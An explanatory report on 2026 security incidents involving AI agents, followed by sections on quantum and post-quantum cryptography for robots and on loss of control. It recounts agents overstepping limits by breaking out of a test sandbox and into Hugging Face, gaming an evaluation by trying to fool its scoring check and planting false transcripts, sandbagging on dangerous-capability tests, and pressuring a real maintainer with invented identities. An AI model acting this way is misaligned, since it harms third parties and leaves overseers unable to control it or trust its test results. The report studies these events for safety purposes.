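Attackers have also attacked AI companies and programmers' AI tools. In May and June 2026, two waves of worms spread through packages of shared code. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* (2026) reports that the worms exploited the settings files of AI coding assistants, including Claude Code and Cursor. The first wave compromised more than 170 packages and two OpenAI employees' devices, from which the attackers stole a limited number of credentials. The worms would have spread through ordinary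 code packages even without the AI assistants.

Very few attacks on robots are on record. The Ecovacs takeovers of 2024 remain the clearest case of strangers hijacking robots in people's homes. The 255 records in the public database of robot flaws describe weaknesses that researchers found rather than attacks. The robot ransomware of 2018 and Makris's drive with the Yarbo were both demonstrations. Fagerland's hacker broke into several companies, including SharkNinja, which makes robot vacuums, but SharkNinja said the agents had reached only a separate website with product support information.

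One possible explanation, based on the cost model, is that a criminal who can break into a company's website for $50 has little reason to learn how a lawnmower works. Modern Robotics & A.I. considers the practical risk to most British households small, and the lack of known victims supports that for now. But the economics could change quickly. The FBI says ARTEX is especially good at finding weaknesses in neglected systems, including the servers behind phone apps. The flaws that exposed Shark's and DJI's vacuums were in such servers.

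Attacks on robots may also go unnoticed. While examining the server that Hookii's mowers report to, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw that an outside computer in Slovenia had been connected for 49 days and had downloaded about 725 megabytes. They don't say whose computer it was. It could have belonged to an engineer or another researcher, but the server still had its default administrator password, so almost anyone could have got in.

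## AI agents that attacked real systems without permission

In almost all the attacks described so far, a person chose the target, or at least the kind of target. In several incidents in 2026, however, AI agents got into real organisations' systems during tests or training without a human attacker choosing the victim. The largest incident started at OpenAI and reached the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

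Outsiders know about the incident mostly from two reports published on 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by three researchers who spent six days at the company. It describes what the agents did and the reasons the agents wrote down. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

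### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a particular flaw. The agent has to exploit that flaw to get a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the filters that block hacking requests from customers. The agents worked in isolated sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a shared server.

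Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model at OpenAI had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

An agent could stop once it finished a solvable task, but it might keep trying an impossible one for days. OpenAI had trained one of the two models, an internal research model, to be highly persistent.

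Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. The next day, a stuck agent left a request for help on the package server, where others found it and replied. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but by 13 July about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the server. Wijk and colleagues found that agents gave each other assignments and vetoed each other's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

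The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package server. On 10 July, one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and posted the credentials on the board. The next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal internal data. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and about 700 eventually took part. Roughly 95% of them ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

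The agents gained administrator access to groups of Hugging Face's servers within 13 hours of first running their own code on one of its machines. They ran code on 41 of the units that process datasets for the site, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They also used accounts belonging to customers of two other companies to store files and relay traffic.

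The known harm was small for an intrusion this deep. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions. It found no sign that the agents had accessed any customer content beyond five datasets that seemed related to ExploitGym or a similar test. An agent also altered a draft of some Hugging Face source code, but the change never reached the live site.

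### Why the agents did it

Early accounts suggested that the agent meant no harm. Fortune (2026) wrote on 29 July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was looking for answers to its test. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew they lacked permission. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included written reasoning. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." "Knew" here means only that an agent wrote something down before acting. It doesn't imply that the model was conscious.

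Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. They didn't use this method because a paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect a second check on how they had obtained the flags. Much of the attack was an attempt to learn how that check worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. But OpenAI had never switched the check on, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

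Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring system and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. The scoring system was the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. OpenAI's report emphasizes the search for solutions more. Wijk and colleagues give more detail, but they used an AI model to classify the agents' motives and had no time to check the results carefully. The exact split is therefore uncertain, though there is good evidence for both motives.

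Agents also influenced each other. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help the group but not themselves. Of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack, over 90% joined the attack, but most of the 533 were already looking for ways to cheat. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in total, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them.

A few agents showed restraint. One refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hijacked account, calling it social engineering. Only three to six agents considered telling a human what was happening, and none of them told anyone.

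OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar cheating more likely. OpenAI also reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents had probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more often as training went on.

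### How OpenAI and Hugging Face found and stopped them

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
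| 27 June | An alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the responders on call advised that they didn't need to stop it |
| 5 July | After the package server failed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests on a rebuilt server |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
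| 19 July | An alert drew OpenAI's attention to agents attacking its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and began containing them |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

The victim ended the attack nearly a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were involved. Chance may also have helped, because many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues couldn't find out why.

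Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in, but not which model it used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, although its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The two companies linked the break-in to OpenAI when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI eventually.

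Shutting everything down took longer than finding the cause. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the affected servers. By 23 July they had reportedly shut down everything that used the research model or others in its family, but six days later they found another version still running.

The independent investigation has important gaps. It covered the agents' behaviour only up to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators had too much text to read in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and describing the agents' actions too favourably. At least 96 transcripts contained false records that agents had planted while practising how to fool the scoring system. The investigators found only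 small, obvious fakes and can't rule out better ones, but the basic account doesn't depend on the transcripts alone, because Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from its own records.

### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some of which dated back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case of unauthorised access on 10 September.

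CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reports that agents using Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also took unauthorised actions during security tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, agents took such actions on the live internet in 10 of the institute's 122 test runs, or about 8%. These runs tested hacking ability, and an assistant that sorts email would presumably act without permission much less often.

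One of the institute's tests became much better known in October. The institute had asked Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve some data. When the model's first attempts failed, it invented identities and used them to press a real software maintainer on GitHub, the code-sharing site, to accept malware. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". Telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people wasn't enough to stop it. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to do this.

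The same timeline includes a less serious case. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. A false tip could still waste detectives' time or point them towards an innocent person.

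Transluce, a research laboratory, found crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack Canada's national library and archives in May and June. The attempts resembled the work of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce couldn't confidently say where they came from. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's agents were involved in incidents on Australian government websites, among other places.

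According to that lawsuit, OpenAI told investigators its agents had got out of its control more than 80 times, though it had made only 27 of these incidents public. No court has tested the allegation, and IBTimes UK points out that the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Until they finish, that figure is a better measure of how much there is to check than of how many organisations the agents harmed.

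### What caused them

An agent can reach a real system because someone mistakenly connected a test to the internet. It can attack a real system because it mistakes the system for part of the test, or because it knowingly goes beyond its task. A single incident can have more than one of these causes, since a mistaken connection gives the agent access but doesn't make it attack.

| Incident | How the agent reached a real system | Evidence that it knew it had gone too far |
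|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | It broke out of a sandbox | Strong: agents wrote that the attack was out of scope |
| Anthropic's first three cases | Misconfigured tests | The misconfiguration doesn't settle it |
| Mythos 5 on GitHub | It acted online during a test on a simulated network | Fairly strong: it was hard to stop even when told that real people were involved |
| Philadelphia police form | Anthropic set it to work on live webpages | Weak: using the page was close to its assigned task |

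Investigators can use network records to find out whether a test had a connection it shouldn't have had, but not whether the agent mistook a company's server for a practice target or knew it was real, because the commands may be exactly the same either way. They need the agent's instructions and reasoning to tell the difference. They can also repeat the test and tell the agent plainly that the target is real. An agent that had made an honest mistake should then stop, so Mythos 5's persistence is more worrying than a misconfigured test.

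Written reasoning isn't perfect evidence either, since a model may not write down everything that affects its actions. It is more convincing when it counts against the agent, as it does in the Hugging Face case. The August investigation didn't cover which training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish both.

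### Loss of control or poor security?

Critics of the AI industry blame many of these incidents on security lapses at the companies. They have a good case with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks, let them share a server and removed the usual safeguards. Its staff then found that agents had taken over the server, and resumed the tests two days later. The managers handling incidents didn't realise at the time that the agents were working together. A more careful company might have prevented the attack without knowing anything new about AI.

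Poor security allowed the agents to get out, but it doesn't explain why they were looking for a way out. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only one specified flaw in one program. Ordinary software on the same badly protected network would have stayed where it was. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and its summary of the incident describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

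This wasn't loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. Hugging Face shut the agents out within three days, and OpenAI later locked away the model. But the incident is evidence of what could lead to loss of control, because the agents evaded oversight and carried out plans that took days, even though they had written that they shouldn't.

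The limited damage is only partly reassuring. The agents were looking for test material, so they had little reason to destroy anything. One of them had a key that could have deleted machines Hugging Face was using, but decided on ethical grounds not to delete them. This is evidence of some restraint, but a less restrained agent could have done a lot of harm before anyone stopped it.

The late discovery is the strongest evidence for the more worrying reading. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and OpenAI took 12 days to connect them to the attack. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But it reached that conclusion by looking back at an attack it already understood, which is easier than recognising a new one.

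On 20 September, according to California's lawsuit, an agent in training escaped its sandbox despite the improved defences and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected it within minutes, much faster than in July, but the run continued for another two hours before staff stepped in. Under the plan OpenAI had published in August, staff should pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes. If the lawsuit is right, better engineering had made agents much easier to catch, but hadn't yet kept them in their sandboxes or ensured that staff would stop them promptly.

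Safeguards on commercial products may help more. In early experiments, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they had the instructions and software it uses for customers. A hundredfold cut would turn 700 attackers into seven. That would be a big improvement, but even a few attackers could do damage, since in July a single agent found both the credentials and the first way in.

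### Paused training and a shelved model

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model and others derived from it. In August it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September article *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

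The September escape led OpenAI to announce a broader pause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the company said it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it had more safeguards. On 28 September it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Associated Press reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns. The model was much better at completing tasks, but the company had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour.

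These pauses delayed OpenAI's work and presumably cost it money, so they are reasonable evidence that it took the problem seriously. They were voluntary, and OpenAI decided when each one ended. California wants a court to order changes to how the company tests its models. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI denies neglecting safety and argues that the lawsuit singles it out for a risk that all major developers face.

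In November, OpenAI also announced a pilot programme that lets Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce examine its models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for signs that models hide unwanted behaviour or get around safeguards. It can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. Outside investigators also have to think about whether companies will invite them back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

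## What quantum computers would and would not change

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on classical computers. People who say today's AI systems and robots can't turn on anyone because they don't run on quantum computers assume that a machine needs quantum hardware to act for itself. That is a question about minds and physics, separate from the more practical question for robot owners of how quantum computers would affect security.

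A quantum computer stores information in qubits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a combination of both. A well-designed quantum program makes the possibilities that lead to wrong answers cancel out. This helps greatly with a few kinds of problem and much less, or not at all, with most others.

### Penrose's argument

The physicist Roger Penrose has made the best-known case that human understanding depends on quantum physics. His argument starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose a computer proves mathematical statements by applying fixed rules to fixed assumptions. Gödel showed that if the rules cover ordinary arithmetic and never lead to a contradiction, the computer can't use them to prove that they never will. Penrose argues that a human mathematician can see that the rules are consistent, so human understanding must involve something no computer can do.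 Computers can, in principle, simulate all known physics, so he concludes that the brain uses undiscovered physics. He expects to find it where gravity affects quantum states, and thinks it operates in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

In *Can computers become conscious?*, his reply to Penrose at a 2016 symposium, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts that people can simply see which formal systems are consistent. He would bet that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but he has no idea about some exotic extensions of set theory, and he relies on trial and error. Gödel's theorem wouldn't stop a program from making the same fallible guesses. Alan Turing had already given essentially this answer in his paper on the Turing test.

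At the symposium, Penrose argued from evolution instead. He said natural selection couldn't have given humans an algorithm for finding mathematical truths, because it wouldn't have helped anyone escape a sabre-toothed tiger. He concluded that evolution must have given them a general capacity for understanding, which he takes to be non-algorithmic. Aaronson replied that claims about what couldn't have evolved have a poor record in biology. Penrose's argument also assumes its conclusion, since a general capacity for understanding might itself be an algorithm.

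Aaronson also sees no compelling reason to believe that any physical process solves problems that no computer can. Quantum mechanics had succeeded for 90 years without the changes Penrose wants, and neuroscientists overwhelmingly look for explanations outside microtubules. Even a brain that could solve such problems might be as "robotic" as a computer, so the theory wouldn't obviously explain consciousness. These objections don't refute Penrose, and Aaronson credits him as almost the only AI sceptic to propose a physical difference between brains and computers.

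But if Penrose is right, an ordinary quantum computer wouldn't be enough either, because his theory requires a process that neither it nor a classical computer can carry out. An ordinary quantum computer follows textbook quantum mechanics, which a classical computer can simulate, though very slowly. A full description of *n* qubits takes up to 2^n numbers, which is about 10^15 for 50 qubits and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. The quantum computer may be vastly faster, but it can't solve any problem that a classical computer with unlimited time and memory couldn't.

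An AI system doesn't need understanding or consciousness, the subjects of Penrose's argument, to commit an unauthorised act. It only needs to choose steps towards a task and have tools to carry them out, as classical machines already do. Hugging Face's servers would have been no safer if the agents had understood nothing. A view like Penrose's therefore doesn't rule out the danger, although Aaronson remarked that it would suggest AI research could go ahead at full speed.

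In November 2026, Anthropic published new mathematical results on encryption that came from unreleased Claude models, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Because Penrose built his case on mathematics, these results count against a reply his defenders might make, that a machine without understanding will fail at anything really difficult. Penrose could still maintain that the models understood none of it, but then we could infer little about what a machine can do from its lack of understanding.

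### How a quantum computer could forge an update

A careful robot maker signs each firmware update with a private key that it keeps secret. Each robot has the matching public key built in and uses it to check the signature. Anyone may know the public key, because an ordinary computer would take far too long to calculate the private key from it.

With RSA, a widely used method, working backwards means finding the two prime numbers whose product is part of the public key. With elliptic-curve methods, it means solving the discrete logarithm problem. IBTimes UK lists both problems among those that public-key encryption depends on. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both quickly.

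To break RSA, Shor's algorithm looks for a repeating pattern. With 15 as a toy public key, dividing the powers of 7 (7, 49, 343, 2,401 and so on) by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat. The pattern is four remainders long, and half of four is two, so the next step uses 7², which is 49. The number below it, 48, shares the factor 3 with 15, and the number above it, 50, shares the factor 5, so 15 = 3 × 5.

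A 2,048-bit RSA key has 617 digits, and its repeating pattern is too long for any classical computer to step through. A quantum computer can find the pattern's length without stepping through it. Longer keys would help only for a while, because the work of a quantum attack grows roughly with the cube of the key's length. Doubling the length makes the attack only about eight times harder.

An attacker who recovered a manufacturer's private signing key with a quantum computer could sign malicious firmware, and every robot that uses that key to verify firmware would accept it as genuine. The attacker would still have to deliver the firmware, perhaps through the vendor's cloud or the robot's local network.

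Encryption with a shared secret key, such as AES, would hold up much better. Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum attack on it, searches *N* possible keys in about √*N* steps. That cuts the search for a 128-bit key from 2^128 steps to about 2^64. Doubling the key to 256 bits brings the search back up to about 2^128 steps, which is infeasible. The US National Security Agency therefore kept AES-256 in CNSA 2.0, its list of quantum-resistant algorithms (Stern, 2026).

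### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a simple test of whether an organisation is leaving the change too late. Let *x* be the number of years a key or a secret must stay secure, *y* the years it takes to replace the old method, and *z* the years until a quantum computer can break it. The organisation has a problem if:

x + y > z.

Suppose a robot's signing key must stay secure for 15 years, the maker needs 3 years to replace it in new robots, and a quantum computer able to break it is 12 years away. The last robot sold with the old key, in year 3, would rely on it until year 18, so attackers could forge updates for that robot for six years. Even if the maker switched keys tomorrow, the robots it sold today would be exposed for their last three years.

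The maker can avoid this if its robots can accept a new public key. It would send an update, signed with the old key, telling them to trust only the new one, and every robot would have to receive that update before year 12. Some devices can't accept a new key because the old one is fixed in a chip. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA has warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the components a device relies on to check its software, may be impossible to update after purchase. Three years may also be optimistic. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the NSA has said that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems.

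Encrypted data is at risk sooner than digital signatures. A spy can record a robot's encrypted video today and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the encryption, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". A forged signature is useful only while a robot still trusts the old key. Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica* explains that it therefore made sense to upgrade encryption before signatures.

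### Hardware, standards and deadlines

Nobody has a reliable value for *z*. No existing quantum computer can break RSA or elliptic-curve encryption, according to Head Topics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography*. Daniel Gardham, who lectures on secure systems at the University of Surrey, says in WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* that a machine powerful enough to threaten this encryption is "not so far away". His opinion is informed but gives no date, and the 12 years in the example are an assumption.

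The US standards institute NIST has finalised the replacements, with ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. These post-quantum methods are designed to withstand quantum computers but run on ordinary chips. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. For firmware, CNSA 2.0 also allows LMS and XMSS, which build signatures from hash functions, calculations that produce a short fingerprint of a file.

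A post-quantum signature from ML-DSA-87, the version of ML-DSA in CNSA 2.0, takes up 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, a popular elliptic-curve signature. The extra size makes no difference to a large firmware file, but it could strain a small motor controller or a robot that signs every message between its programs.

MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives the deadlines for US federal agencies, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives those for large British organisations. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) gives the date for national security systems.

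| Deadline | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | US national security systems | CNSA 2.0 deadline |
| 2028 | Large British organisations | Have a plan |
| End of 2030 | US agencies' most important systems | Post-quantum key agreement |
| End of 2031 | US agencies' most important systems | Post-quantum signatures |
| 2035 | Other US agency systems, and large British organisations | Finish the change |

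None of these dates binds companies that sell household robot vacuums. Post-quantum signatures also lag behind encryption in practice. WSVN reports that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, but in a test of 40 well-known websites described by Xataka, 37 used post-quantum encryption and none used post-quantum signatures. The extra year for signatures is based on the assumption that an attacker needs a quantum computer, which began to look doubtful in December 2026.

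### The December 2026 warning

On 2 December, the NSA advised moving immediately to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use." The accompanying advisory, *Immediate Actions to Push Toward Post-Quantum*, names no broken algorithm. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reports that it tells operators of national security systems to flag EdDSA signatures and every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521. For roots of trust, the NSA still recommends P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA and allows 2,048-bit RSA on older systems.

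The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves such as P-256 and Curve25519 were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He thinks the attack probably runs on ordinary computers, because the advisory mentions no advance in quantum computing.

Two other accounts support him. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* describes a "substantial advance in classical cryptanalysis", meaning code-breaking without a quantum computer, against at least one widely used public-key system. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, hasn't been told the details. According to Head Topics, an unnamed source told NBC News that OpenAI and Anthropic had found flaws that sharply cut the time needed to break P-256 and Curve25519. The source said RSA wasn't affected.

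Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had a private briefing and told people to assume that RSA was affected too. This may simply be caution. The NSA's advisory is better evidence than his warning, because the agency would be unlikely to recommend RSA for the most sensitive US systems if it believed somebody could break it.

The list may also have a more innocent explanation. Xataka cites Ryan Hurst's reminder that the NSA has required P-384 for years and that it dropped P-256 in 2015 without anyone confirming an attack. This makes the absence of 256-bit curves less significant, but it doesn't explain why EdDSA appears on the list now. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the agency has known about a weakness all along and that AI has rediscovered it. This is speculation based on the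 agency's choices, which could also reflect a preference for a larger safety margin.

The attack therefore probably affects 256-bit elliptic curves and probably doesn't need a quantum computer, but the NSA hasn't confirmed either point. AI could plausibly have found such a weakness. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported in July that its Mythos Preview model helped researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system relied on.

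#### Could an attacker use it on robots?

A weakness can still be expensive to exploit. In a joint statement on the same day, the NSA and two other US government bodies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." Mozilla assumes that well-funded states could now be able to break at least one widely used system, which would put a small number of valuable targets at risk.

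A robot maker's signing key could be one of those targets, because a single key may be enough to reach a whole product line. In a made-up example where breaking the key costs $5 million and 50,000 robots trust it, the attack costs $100 per robot. That is far too much for a thief who expects to make $10 from each home's Wi-Fi password, but a spy interested in robots at police stations and power plants might find it cheap. The price could also fall, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility that somebody will steal code-breaking methods from the AI companies that discovered them.

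The NSA advises operators to isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately. For a robot with a vulnerable key fixed in its chip, isolation and monitoring may be the only protection short of new hardware.

#### The lattice result

Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the methods everyone was supposed to move to. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* quotes a US official who said the warning was about a different discovery.

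The lattice attack would need a quantum computer too large to build. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that it would take at least 2^1000 qubits, and therefore many more atoms than the observable universe contains. At the key sizes people use, existing attacks are faster, and those are impractical too. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that an independent group of cryptographers recommended continuing the transition, because a quantum computer could break today's methods with far fewer resources than the lattice attack needs. But Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use.

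The cryptographers also encouraged hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. Firefox already combines Curve25519 with ML-KEM where websites support it, so those connections should stay private even if the curve is broken. A robot maker worried about lattices could sign its firmware with LMS or XMSS, which don't depend on them. It would need to track which one-time keys it has used, because signing twice with the same key can let an attacker forge signatures.

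### The flaws that open robots today

People who take over robots now don't need to break sound encryption. The attacks on Unitree's robots, Shark's vacuums and the Vision 60 relied on shared keys, missing permission checks and a page with no login.

Post-quantum algorithms wouldn't have prevented these attacks either. If Unitree had used ML-KEM but put the same private key in every robot, anyone who bought one could still have extracted the key. Code that checks signatures can also contain mistakes even when the mathematics is sound. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models found a flaw, now patched, in Caliptra, an open-source security chip design.

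A robot maker with a small security budget would prevent more break-ins today by fixing its logins and permissions than by switching to quantum-resistant signatures. But it can add a missing check to its servers at any time, whereas a key fixed in a chip may last the robot's whole life. Anyone designing a robot now should make that key replaceable before the first one ships.

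## Hacking and loss of control compared

Comparing hacking with loss of control is harder than comparing better logins with quantum-resistant signatures for a robot, since both of those are defences against break-ins. People hack computers every day, but there is no known case of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, where AI systems are outside anyone's control and there is no practical way to regain it.

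| Measure | People hacking AI systems and robots | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be true | Somebody has a motive and finds a flaw or a password | AI systems can undermine human control, tend to do so, and run somewhere that gives them the chance |
| How often so far | Repeated theft of AI access, very few known attacks on robots | No known case, but agents broke into real systems several times in 2026 |
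| Harm so far | Stolen keys and data, bills of up to $1 million, no widely known injury from a hacked robot | None, and limited known damage from the 2026 break-ins |
| Greatest plausible harm | Many deaths, if one attacker controlled a large fleet of capable robots | Human extinction, in the view of some experts |
| Can people undo it? | Usually, except for leaked secrets and injuries | No, or only at enormous cost |
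| Warning | Researchers often publish a flaw before any known attack | Smaller incidents, and safety tests if they work |
| Defences | Well understood but often missing | Some exist, but none has been proven against much more capable AI |

This comparison is uneven because loss of control has to last by definition, while a break-in counts as hacking even if the owner fixes it quickly. The table therefore compares all hacking, serious or trivial, with only the worst AI failures. It would be fairer to compare ordinary hacking by people with the agents' break-ins of 2026, and the worst attack people could carry out with loss of control. People have probably done more harm than the agents so far, but nobody has data for the second comparison.

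A hacker may need only one flaw, while a loss of control would require several abilities in one system or group of systems. Bengio and colleagues' list includes planning, deceiving people, recognising tests, evading oversight and making copies that keep running. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough. In February 2026, models couldn't reliably complete some of the steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. Agents also tended to lose track of long tasks, but by July hundreds of OpenAI's agents were coordinating an attack that lasted days.

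Warning signs are less reliable for loss of control than for hacking, because developers rely heavily on tests and models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. In some experiments, models did worse than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them a high score would lead to restrictions. The July break-in was itself a useful warning, but in May OpenAI's staff had already seen agents reach the internet without permission.

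Bengio and colleagues describe this as an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may commit to measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. They also write that managing a potential loss of control could take substantial preparation. Experts who accept all of this can still disagree about what to do first.

### The case for present harms

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue for treating AI like other powerful technologies, such as electricity. They worry most about people and organisations using AI for their own ends. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, "by far" the most speculative of the dangers they discuss.

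They call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare this to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because everyone knows it could happen and no measurement will reveal whether it will.

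Narayanan and Kapoor examine the idea of an AI takeover through a well-known thought experiment, in which an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources to do it. They think nobody would give such a system that much power. If a company asked a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it broke traffic laws or stole them, the company would shut it down and redesign it. An AI system has to behave well in small jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones, so one that takes orders too literally would fail early.

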